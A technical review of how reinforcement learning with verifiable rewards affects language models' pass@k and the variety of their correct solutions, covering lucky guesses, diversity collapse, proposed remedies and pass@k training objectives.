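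### Lucky guesses at large k

An answer matcher checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a model given many attempts can succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts, 64% within 1,024 and practically all of them within 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but high coverage over thousands of attempts is still weak evidence of reasoning.

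Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind some of them. Among GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. In this check, the base model's success on most of these problems was therefore not just luck, although the AIME sample is tiny.

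Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an example where guessing matters much more. In a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, the base model reached a pass@k of 100% by 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's pass rate is at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

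pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

At k = 1, every threshold has equal weight. At k = 256, thresholds below 1% have 92% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model succeeds at least occasionally.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on harder or altered versions. Training raised the share of problems the model solved in at least 20% of attempts from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share it solved in at least 80% of attempts from 1.1% to 12.0%. On the altered probability problems, the base model still had a much higher pass@k at large k, but its advantage disappeared when a problem counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of attempts were correct.

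Cover@τ is useful for choosing a model to deploy, but it doesn't settle whether training adds new abilities, because a threshold of 20% removes the rare but sound solutions in dispute along with the lucky guesses.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, address the guessing problem with CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's trained version of it. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each chain of thought several times, and the team computed the score three ways, requiring at least one, most or all of the judgments to be favourable.

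The base model caught up as usual under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. Training made little difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model solves nearly everything with enough attempts, and did not improve results on Minerva.

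The AIME result is the strongest evidence in mathematics against the argument from the crossing curves, but it depends on how well a small model judges the solutions. That model may wrongly reject a base model's solution for being untidy or skipping steps, and training tends to make solutions more complete. The team checked doubtful cases by hand, which helps, but a blind comparison by human graders would be more convincing.

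Programming tasks mostly avoid the problem of lucky guesses, because a guessed program rarely passes a full test suite, but studies of them still report conflicting results. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained with RLVR from a distilled model, had higher pass@k than its starting point at up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also kept its lead, which came entirely from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had tested other models on the same family of problems and found the usual crossing, where the starting model overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts grows. The training recipe apparently makes a difference, so neither result holds for RLVR in general.

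### Longer training

Another reply is that the early models hadn't trained for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from Nvidia, trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a broad mixture of tasks. It combined GRPO with clip-higher, dynamic sampling and a KL penalty. Nvidia reported that the model learned to solve tasks that the starting model did badly on, notably puzzles in which letters form two-dimensional patterns.

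*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run whose scores on programming problems suddenly dropped when the team simply continued it. In other cases, progress stalled and the distance from the reference model jumped. The team fixed these problems by replacing the reference model with a copy of the current one and clearing the optimizer's memory of past updates. This reset lets the model move further from its starting point.

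According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL with 16 attempts per problem stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Raising the number of attempts to 512 then added 1.48 points on programming tasks, while continuing with 16 added 0.74. These are average scores, which can rise without any increase in coverage.

Wu and colleagues tested the coverage of ProRL's models and several others, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of the seven authors had also worked on ProRL, so this was hardly a hostile test. They counted the problems that both models solved, those that only the trained model solved (gained) and those that only the starting model solved (lost):

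| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but most of these changes are small compared with the number of problems solved both before and after training. ProRL both gained and lost puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated reasoning tasks. Some of the gains and losses will be due to luck, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts could easily miss it next time. But luck affects gains and losses alike, so it doesn't explain why the losses were consistently larger.

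Lucky guesses are a more serious difficulty for some of these comparisons. On AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and the trained model solved 83.3%. Random guessing would beat both with that many attempts. The three-problem difference may be due as much to more varied wrong reasoning in the starting model as to more varied correct reasoning.

### Problems gained and problems lost

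Coverage can fall overall even when the trained model solves some problems that the base model could not. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved and the trained model no longer solves, alongside the final score. Several studies from 2026 track individual problems in this way.

The most detailed study is *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and gave it 256 attempts at each of 976 held-out problems. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of these problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and failed every attempt at 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved.

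The paper argues that RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems, but that training too long on problems it already solves then hides the gain. If so, the decline in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues reported can't by itself show that a model learned nothing new. That logic is sound, but many of the 70 successes may be due to chance. The base model would probably have solved some of the 265 problems in a second batch of attempts, because a model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time.

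Repeated successes are better evidence. If a problem's pass rate hasn't changed and two batches of 256 attempts produce five successes in total, all five fall in the second batch with a probability of about 3%. Chen and colleagues report how many problems pass this test:

| Comparison with the base model | Problems | With at least five successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gained after epoch 2 | 70 | 3 |
| Gained after epoch 20 | 38 | 3 |
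| Lost after epoch 20 | 152 | 32 |

The last column counts the trained model's successes on gained problems and the base model's on lost ones. By this standard, there is much stronger evidence for the losses than for the gains. Even the three gains are somewhat uncertain, because with 265 problems, an unusual result is more likely to occur somewhere by chance.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, using a reward of −1 for failure so that these problems still produced an update. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more passes lowered pass@256, which suggests that the choice of training problems affects whether coverage grows. They ran each method only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

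#### A small rise in OLMo-2-1B

Coverage doesn't always fall, even in ordinary training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 saved versions on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so the increase amounts to three more problems solved. The earliest version came 200 steps into training, so the comparison leaves out any earlier changes.

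Bangera and Gupta base their title's claim on the model's internal activity. They put arithmetic mistakes into worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from that activity. For one type of mistake, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout the model's training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another classifier, built to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but barely beat chance at the reasoning steps.

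This suggests that the model's internal representation of arithmetic mistakes stayed much the same. It doesn't prove the paper's claim that the knowledge behind the newly solved problems was already in the model, because a model could learn a new way to set up a problem without changing how it represents an addition mistake.

#### A curriculum with a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger increase. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem, then selected ten problems it rarely solved and ten just beyond its ability. They trained it on a stronger model's written solutions to these twenty, then ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit its current level. They repeated this cycle three times.

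This training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed 538 problems in total, counting each model's failures separately. After this training, the models solved 226 of those problems but failed 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

These gains don't show what RLVR can do alone, because the teacher's solutions add outside information. Twenty examples per round are far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, but they target the problems that give GRPO no signal. Some of the starting scores also look wrong. The study reports that DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge mathematical reasoning, has a pass@1 of 15.2% on MATH-500 and zero on AIME 2024. The evaluation probably cut off the model's long responses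 or failed to recognise its answers. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish in the expected format.

### Why studies find opposite results

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to explain both the gains and the losses through *primacy bias*, a neural network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They argue that RLVR quickly improves performance on problems that suit the model's existing representations, while harder problems need changes that come slowly and can damage older skills.

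They began with a small image classifier, where they could control all of the training. They pretrained it on data in which some classes were common and others rare, then used GRPO with a reward for choosing the right class. Coverage shrank when GRPO started from the pretrained network, but not when it started from random weights. Training mainly on the rare classes raised coverage until the network began to forget the common ones.

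They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different parts of the MATH training set. The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better than training on the full dataset, but it improved on the base model by about one point at most. When training continued to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell overall but kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. Some rise is inevitable on these problems because they were selected for the base model's failures and their score can't go below zero. But training on the full dataset didn't produce a similar increase, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

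On familiar mathematics benchmarks, the base model can eventually solve most of the problems, so training can add few solved problems but lose many. The opposite is true on unfamiliar puzzles. A recalculation from Wu and colleagues' counts partly supports this account. In mathematics, the second version of ProRL solved 9 of the 136 problems that its starting model had failed, and failed 62 of the 1,411 that the starting model had solved. In other domains, it solved 39 of 705 previously failed problems and failed 113 of 1,152 previously solved ones. The success rate on previously failed problems was about 6% in both cases, but there were far more of these problems outside mathematics. Losses still exceeded gains in both cases, so the mix of problems can't explain everything.

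The effect of RLVR also seems to depend on what the model learned just before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model had first trained on written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but barely raised pass@32 or even lowered it. The paper suggests that the written solutions had already taught the model what it would otherwise have discovered through reinforcement learning. If so, supervised training and RLVR are partly interchangeable ways to increase coverage, although 32 attempts are too few to show whether the directly trained model learned anything new in practice.

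### Solutions the base model would practically never produce

In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. It is hard to believe that a base model would have produced those proofs in any practical number of attempts. But published accounts don't seem to separate the contribution of RLVR from those of pretraining, larger models, long searches and human guidance, so the proofs don't show whether RLVR itself gave the models new abilities.

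A controlled experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the training much better. They based programming puzzles on *Manufactoria*, an old browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles and a new text syntax for the factories, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In the main family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours.

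Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve any of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures and no success, its average pass rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. Ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as expected when every group fails. The team then took a different route:

1. They gave the model partial credit for the share of test cases that its program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions.
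2. They took a model from this warm-up and switched to a reward for passing every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded.
3. The success rate then climbed abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole test set.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions the starting model would practically never find. The model saw no worked solutions from a teacher, and lucky guesses can't explain a success rate near 100%. But pass/fail rewards alone didn't achieve this. Partial credit first brought the model to a point where it occasionally produced complete solutions, and the pass/fail stage then made it do so reliably. Many mathematics problems have no equivalent of test cases for rewarding partial progress.

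In other tests, with simulations of bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions of familiar tasks and combine skills they had practised separately. But the models did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position that makes a ball's motion repeat forever.

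## Why does the model's range of correct solutions shrink?

Trained models often stop finding solutions that their base models found occasionally, even though training doesn't penalise correct answers. This happens partly because every correct solution gets the same reward, and partly because the updates strengthen common solutions more than rare ones.

### Every correct solution earns the same reward

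Suppose a base model writes one correct solution to a problem with probability 0.3, another correct solution with probability 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.6. A model that always writes the first solution has a pass rate of 100%, and so does one that always writes the second or mixes the two in any proportion. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that infinitely many distributions therefore maximise a 0/1 reward, and that the reward does not favour the more varied ones.

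A KL penalty breaks the tie. If training maximises the pass rate minus β times the divergence from the base model, the best possible distribution is

π(y) = base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies every correct solution by the same factor, so the 3:1 ratio between the two survives. With β = 0.38, the three probabilities become 0.675, 0.225 and 0.1. As β shrinks towards zero, they approach 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which is the base model conditioned on being correct. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is the closest to the base model. A vanishing penalty therefore picks out a single varied solution to the problem, while no penalty at all picks out none.

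Training towards that target directly would be simpler, but the usual divergence is infinite for every model, so it can't be used to compare models. This divergence averages log(π/target) over the model's own responses. It is infinite because the target gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, while a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability. The divergence in the opposite direction is finite, and minimising it amounts to supervised training on the base model's correct solutions, much as STaR did.

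The network may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with three-symbol sequences that count as correct if the first and last symbols match, and a model that chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one. Training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, but 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. More varied models of the same kind exist, but the one closest to the target (in the finite divergence) is correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. This kind of model has to trade variety against accuracy more sharply than a real transformer, which can use all the earlier symbols. But Dymetman found that a model without this restriction also collapsed under a weak penalty, so the outcome depends on the course of training as well as on the best model it could reach.

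### Likely solutions gain faster

To follow that route, treat each complete solution as a single choice whose probability is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable score, its *logit*. The gradient of the pass rate p with respect to the logit of solution i is

p_i × (r_i − p),

where p_i is the solution's probability and r_i its reward. In the example, p is 0.4. The gradient is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common correct solution, 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 for the wrong answers, treated as one choice. Both correct solutions gain, but the common one's logit rises three times as fast, so the gap between them widens.

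Following this gradient in very small steps gives the values below. The last column is the entropy, or spread, of the three probabilities.

| Pass rate | Common correct solution | Rare correct solution | Rare solution if the ratio stayed 3:1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

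The rare solution's probability rises at first, while the wrong answers still have plenty of probability to lose. By a pass rate of 90% it has fallen back to its original value, and by 99% it has dropped to less than half of that. This happens even with the exact gradient, without sampling error. GRPO's average update points in the same direction.

Pass@k on this problem never falls, because it depends only on the total pass rate. The harm appears on other problems, where the method behind the rare solution may be the only one that works. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *F-GRPO* that pass@k can fall even without a loss of alternative solutions within each problem. They trained a model on mazes with one correct route each, and pass@k at large k still dropped early in GRPO training.

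Methods also differ in how often they succeed, and even a KL penalty may not preserve the less successful ones. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups attempts into "strategies", sets of attempts that updates tend to make more or less likely together. If the penalised optimum applies to whole strategies, each one's probability grows by a factor of e^(average reward/β). At β = 0.04, the probability of a strategy that works 90% of the time grows about 1,800 times as much as that of one that works 60% of the time.

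Huang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that GRPO, DAPO and GSPO concentrate nearly all the probability on one strategy. They attribute sudden late drops in accuracy to this concentration, and observed such drops with five training recipes on Qwen and Phi models. However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long training run ended with high accuracy, so the drops are not inevitable in practice.

### Small groups miss rare solutions

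Real training estimates the gradient from a handful of attempts. If τ is the probability of the rare correct solution, Plyusov and colleagues show that a group of G attempts produces an update but contains no example of that solution with probability

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G.

The first term counts every group without the rare solution, and the other two subtract the groups that are all correct or all wrong. In the example, the result is 36% for groups of 2, 52% for groups of 4, 41% for 8, 19% for 16 and 3% for 32. The risk is highest for groups of intermediate size because very small groups are often all correct or all wrong and change nothing, while large groups usually include the rare solution.

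Training can make a correct solution less likely when the group doesn't include it. For the second row of the table, suppose a group contains the common solution and a wrong answer but not the rare solution. In Plyusov and colleagues' simplified model, the logits then change in proportion to +0.24 for the common solution, −0.07 for the rare one and −0.17 for the wrong answers. The pass rate rises, but the rare solution becomes less likely, so the next group is more likely to miss it again.

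Chance alone can start this process. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated GRPO-style training on 300 possible responses, including two sets of correct responses that were equally likely at the start. Sampling noise drove the two sets apart, generally further with smaller groups. They then ran 900 simulations, some with unequal starting points. In 92% of them, one set fell below one expected attempt per group within 1,000 steps, and only 2.6% of those sets recovered in the next 200 updates. Recovery may be more common in a real model because, unlike in the simulation, practice on one problem can revive a method that has become rare on another.

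Plyusov and colleagues also varied the group size when training Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Attempts per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

The dip in the middle fits the theory, and so does a separate measurement, in which correct solutions that the base model rarely wrote lost the most likelihood with groups of 8 and the least with groups of 2. The theory can't predict where the dip should fall for a language model, because p and τ differ between problems and change during training. Groups of 2 did surprisingly well. Their pass@1 rose by 25 points, compared with 26 for groups of 8, and their pass@256 rose above the base model's.

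### Entropy collapse

Researchers often track narrowing through the entropy of the model's token probabilities. In *entropy collapse*, it falls so far that repeated attempts become nearly identical. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give a formula from earlier work for the change in entropy after one small update:

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log p_i, p_i A_i),

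where η is the learning rate, A_i is the advantage of choice i, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when its two quantities tend to rise together. Entropy therefore falls when the likely choices are also the ones with positive advantages, which becomes the normal state as a model improves.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of how varied the correct solutions are, because wrong answers contribute to it too. In the worked example, entropy first rises from 0.90 to 0.94 because the most likely answer at the start is wrong, even though the rare solution's share of the probability on correct answers falls from the first step. Steady entropy therefore doesn't prove that the correct solutions remain varied, and some of the later fall in entropy comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

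*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists several other proposed causes of collapse, including the clipping rule, which clip-higher was designed to loosen, and the network's architecture. The paper itself suggests that random error accumulates over a long training run and gradually degrades the model's target distribution. All of these causes could operate at once.

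### The narrowing starts at the first step of a solution

A model could lose a solution because it no longer starts it or can no longer finish it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguish these causes using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 is one way to reach 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A solver can list every solution, so the researchers could measure what share a model finds.

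One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of valid solutions found fell from 34% to 11%. Both had risen before step 50 as the model learned the required answer format, which the base model rarely used. The share also halved on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, so the decline didn't come only from hard puzzles that it no longer solved.

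Zhou and Li then measured how the probability of solver-written solutions changed between steps 25 and 275. Each token up to the first arithmetic operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while each token after it became only about 1.3 times less likely. A public series of models trained with GRPO showed the same contrast.

The late model could still finish many of the solutions it no longer started on its own. When the prompt supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", it completed a valid solution with that opening 21% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. The early model did so 11% of the time with the same kind of hint. Training had therefore narrowed the model's choice of openings but improved its arithmetic after the opening.

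This result is easier to get on Countdown, because only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation follow the opening, and longer problems leave more room for error. Even so, when Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that the base model had used but the trained models had stopped using, the trained models reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500.

### Which problems a model stops solving

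*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* looks for the losses in "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. On the harder of these problems, most groups of eight attempts contain no correct one, so they don't reinforce the rare solution. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the shared weights.

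The study sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's pass rate and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times. On average, the trained model could no longer solve 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, and pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points. In a second method, the base model attempted each problem eight times. If all eight attempts failed, the method replaced the GRPO update on that problem with a KL penalty towards the base model. This reduced the number of lost problems to 91. On held-out problems from Omni-MATH, pass@1 was 29.0% instead of 25.1%, and pass@256 was 73.0% instead of 68.3%. In single runs, applying a KL penalty or an entropy bonus to every problem raised pass@256 by about two points but lowered pass@1 by one to two points.

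These numbers need confirmation. The paper reports 201 losses across all problems, but it counts more than that among boundary problems alone. On both benchmarks, the pass@1 and pass@256 scores of its first GRPO run, which lasted 1,000 steps, also match to the decimal those that Yue and colleagues reported after 150 steps. The proposed mechanism is plausible and fits the group-size results, but the study adds little reliable evidence for it.

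### What preserves variety, and what it costs

Plyusov and colleagues' remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies the advantages in each group by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with six correct attempts out of eight gets half of its usual weight, and a group with two gets 87%. This slows training on problems where the common solution already dominates. They compared it with other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight throughout:

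| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 |

None of the remedies lowered pass@1 by more than 0.1 points relative to GRPO. F-GRPO had the best pass@1 but only restored pass@256 to about the base model's level. Lowering the learning rate achieved five of F-GRPO's six points of improvement in pass@256, so much of the benefit may come from changing the model less. The KL penalty did better than F-GRPO at large k, though it requires running a reference model. Still, F-GRPO consistently improved on the unmodified algorithms. Across three models, each trained with GRPO, DAPO and CISPO, it raised pass@256 by an average of 3.9 points without lowering pass@1 in mathematics.

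*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives less weight to attempts that the model was likely to write and to tokens that are already dominant. On three models, its average pass@64 was 3.1, 3.6 and 11.3 points higher than GRPO's, with similar results at small k. The largest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B, where GRPO had sharply lowered pass@64, but the model trained with ReCo still scored two points below the base model.

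#### Replaying the base model's solutions

Reweighting can't help a solution that never appears in a group, so Li and colleagues store up to three different correct solutions per problem from the base model. Their method adds supervised training on a stored solution only if it has become less likely than it was originally, and concentrates that training on the tokens that have lost the most probability.

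Ba and colleagues tested evolution strategies, which update the model without the usual gradient. The method makes many randomly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. The table compares both methods with GRPO, using averages over each study's benchmarks. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@k, with k = 8 for replay and k = 32 for evolution strategies.

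| Method and model | Base model | GRPO | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.9 / 44.2 | 24.8 / 45.4 | 24.9 / 46.9 |
| Replay, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 / 59.9 | 37.9 / 60.2 | 41.2 / 61.1 |
| Evolution, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |
| Evolution, Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Evolution, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |

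Replay does not lower pass@1 here, but the base model must attempt each of 7,500 training problems 128 times before training starts. When replay ran continuously, without the check for lost probability, it reduced the larger model's pass@1 from 41.2 to 38.5 and left that model close to its starting point. The tests cover only small models, and eight attempts give little information about rare solutions.

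Evolution strategies scored one to three points lower than GRPO on pass@1. On the 7-billion-parameter model, both scores are almost the same as before training, so the method preserved variety mainly because the model learned very little. Running evolution strategies before GRPO worked well on the distilled model (52.3 / 79.2), but on Llama it scored below GRPO alone on both measures.

#### Learning mainly from failures

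*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that penalising wrong attempts, with no reward for correct ones, improves pass@k over a wide range of k and often matches or beats PPO and GRPO. The paper's explanation is that the penalties move probability from wrong answers to other answers that are already plausible under the model.

In the worked example, penalising failures gives the same average gradient as rewarding successes, 0.18 for the common correct solution and 0.06 for the rarer one, so it doesn't stop the common solution from pulling ahead. The individual updates differ, however, because rewarding one correct solution lowers the other's logit, while penalising a wrong answer raises both. Learning from failures should therefore reduce the loss of correct solutions by chance in small groups.

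The benefit of training only on failures depends on the model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that this only matched DAPO's pass@32 on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. The reward on training problems also rose more slowly, or fell faster, than it did with training on successes. The earlier paper recommends a compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps the reward for correct attempts but gives failures more weight.

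#### Restoring variety after training

Zhou and Li tried to recover lost Countdown solutions without retraining. Their model from late in training had a pass@1 of 27.8% and found 11.1% of valid solutions in 64 attempts per puzzle. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, raised the share of solutions found to 12.7% but lowered pass@1 to 26.4%. Blending the weights of the later layers with those from step 50 raised the share to 15.2% and pass@1 to 30.5%, though the gain in pass@1 was small enough to be chance. Taking half of the attempts from the step-50 model raised the share the most, to 21.1%, but lowered pass@1 to 16.1%.

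## How is a model trained to succeed at least once in k attempts?

GRPO and RLOO reward each attempt for its own result, so they train a model to succeed with a single attempt. Many systems instead make several attempts and keep one that passes a check, so pass@k is more relevant for them. Training can optimize pass@k directly by rewarding the attempts at a problem jointly. In most published experiments this raises pass@k, often while lowering pass@1 by a few points, although on very hard tasks both can rise.

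### How the gradient changes

For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chain rule gives its gradient:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p.

The gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient of the pass rate multiplied by k times the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more success makes a difference. For k = 8, this multiplier is 7.5 at a pass rate of 1%, 1 at about 26%, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%. Training for pass@8 therefore gives more weight than ordinary training to problems with pass rates below about 26%, and very little to problems the model usually solves.

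### PKPO: rewarding sets of attempts

The trainer doesn't know p and has to work from a group of n attempts, of which c are correct. The unbiased estimate of pass@k, as in the Codex tests, is the share of sets of k attempts with at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k, so the group needs at least k attempts. Their method, PKPO, uses the same counting to give every attempt a reward:

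- a correct attempt gets k/n
- a wrong attempt gets k/n × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

The factor in square brackets is the estimated pass@(k−1) of the other n − 1 attempts.

A wrong attempt can receive some reward because the objective scores whole sets of k attempts. The probability of sampling a particular set is the product of the probabilities of its members, so training that makes a successful set more likely pushes up the probability of every member, including the wrong ones. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two of them correct, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts from eight, and each attempt belongs to 35 of these sets. All 35 sets that include a given correct attempt succeed. Of the 35 that include a given wrong attempt, 25 succeed because they also include at least one correct attempt. Each attempt receives 1/70 for every successful set it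 belongs to, for a total of 0.50 for a correct attempt and 0.36 for a wrong one.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Estimated pass@4 | Reward, correct | Reward, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 5 to 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model learns from the gap between the two rewards, which shrinks as the number of correct attempts grows. With five correct attempts out of eight, only three are wrong, too few to fill a set of four. Every set therefore succeeds, both rewards are 0.50, and the model gets no training signal. GRPO would still learn from this group. A dynamic-sampling filter that discards only groups with zero or eight correct attempts would keep it, even though it provides no signal under the pass@k objective.

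### Finding a baseline

Both rewards in the example are positive, so without a baseline, training pushes up the probability of all eight attempts and relies on these increases to cancel out over many groups, as plain REINFORCE does. The usual remedy is to subtract the average reward of the other attempts, but this biases the gradient estimate here. Each attempt's reward depends on the rest of its group, so the average reward of the others still depends on that attempt.

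Walder and Karkhanis instead subtract from each set's result the result the set would have had without the attempt. A correct attempt then earns credit only in sets where it is the sole success, and a wrong attempt earns zero. In the example, a correct attempt is the sole success in 20 sets, so it gets 20/70, or 0.29.

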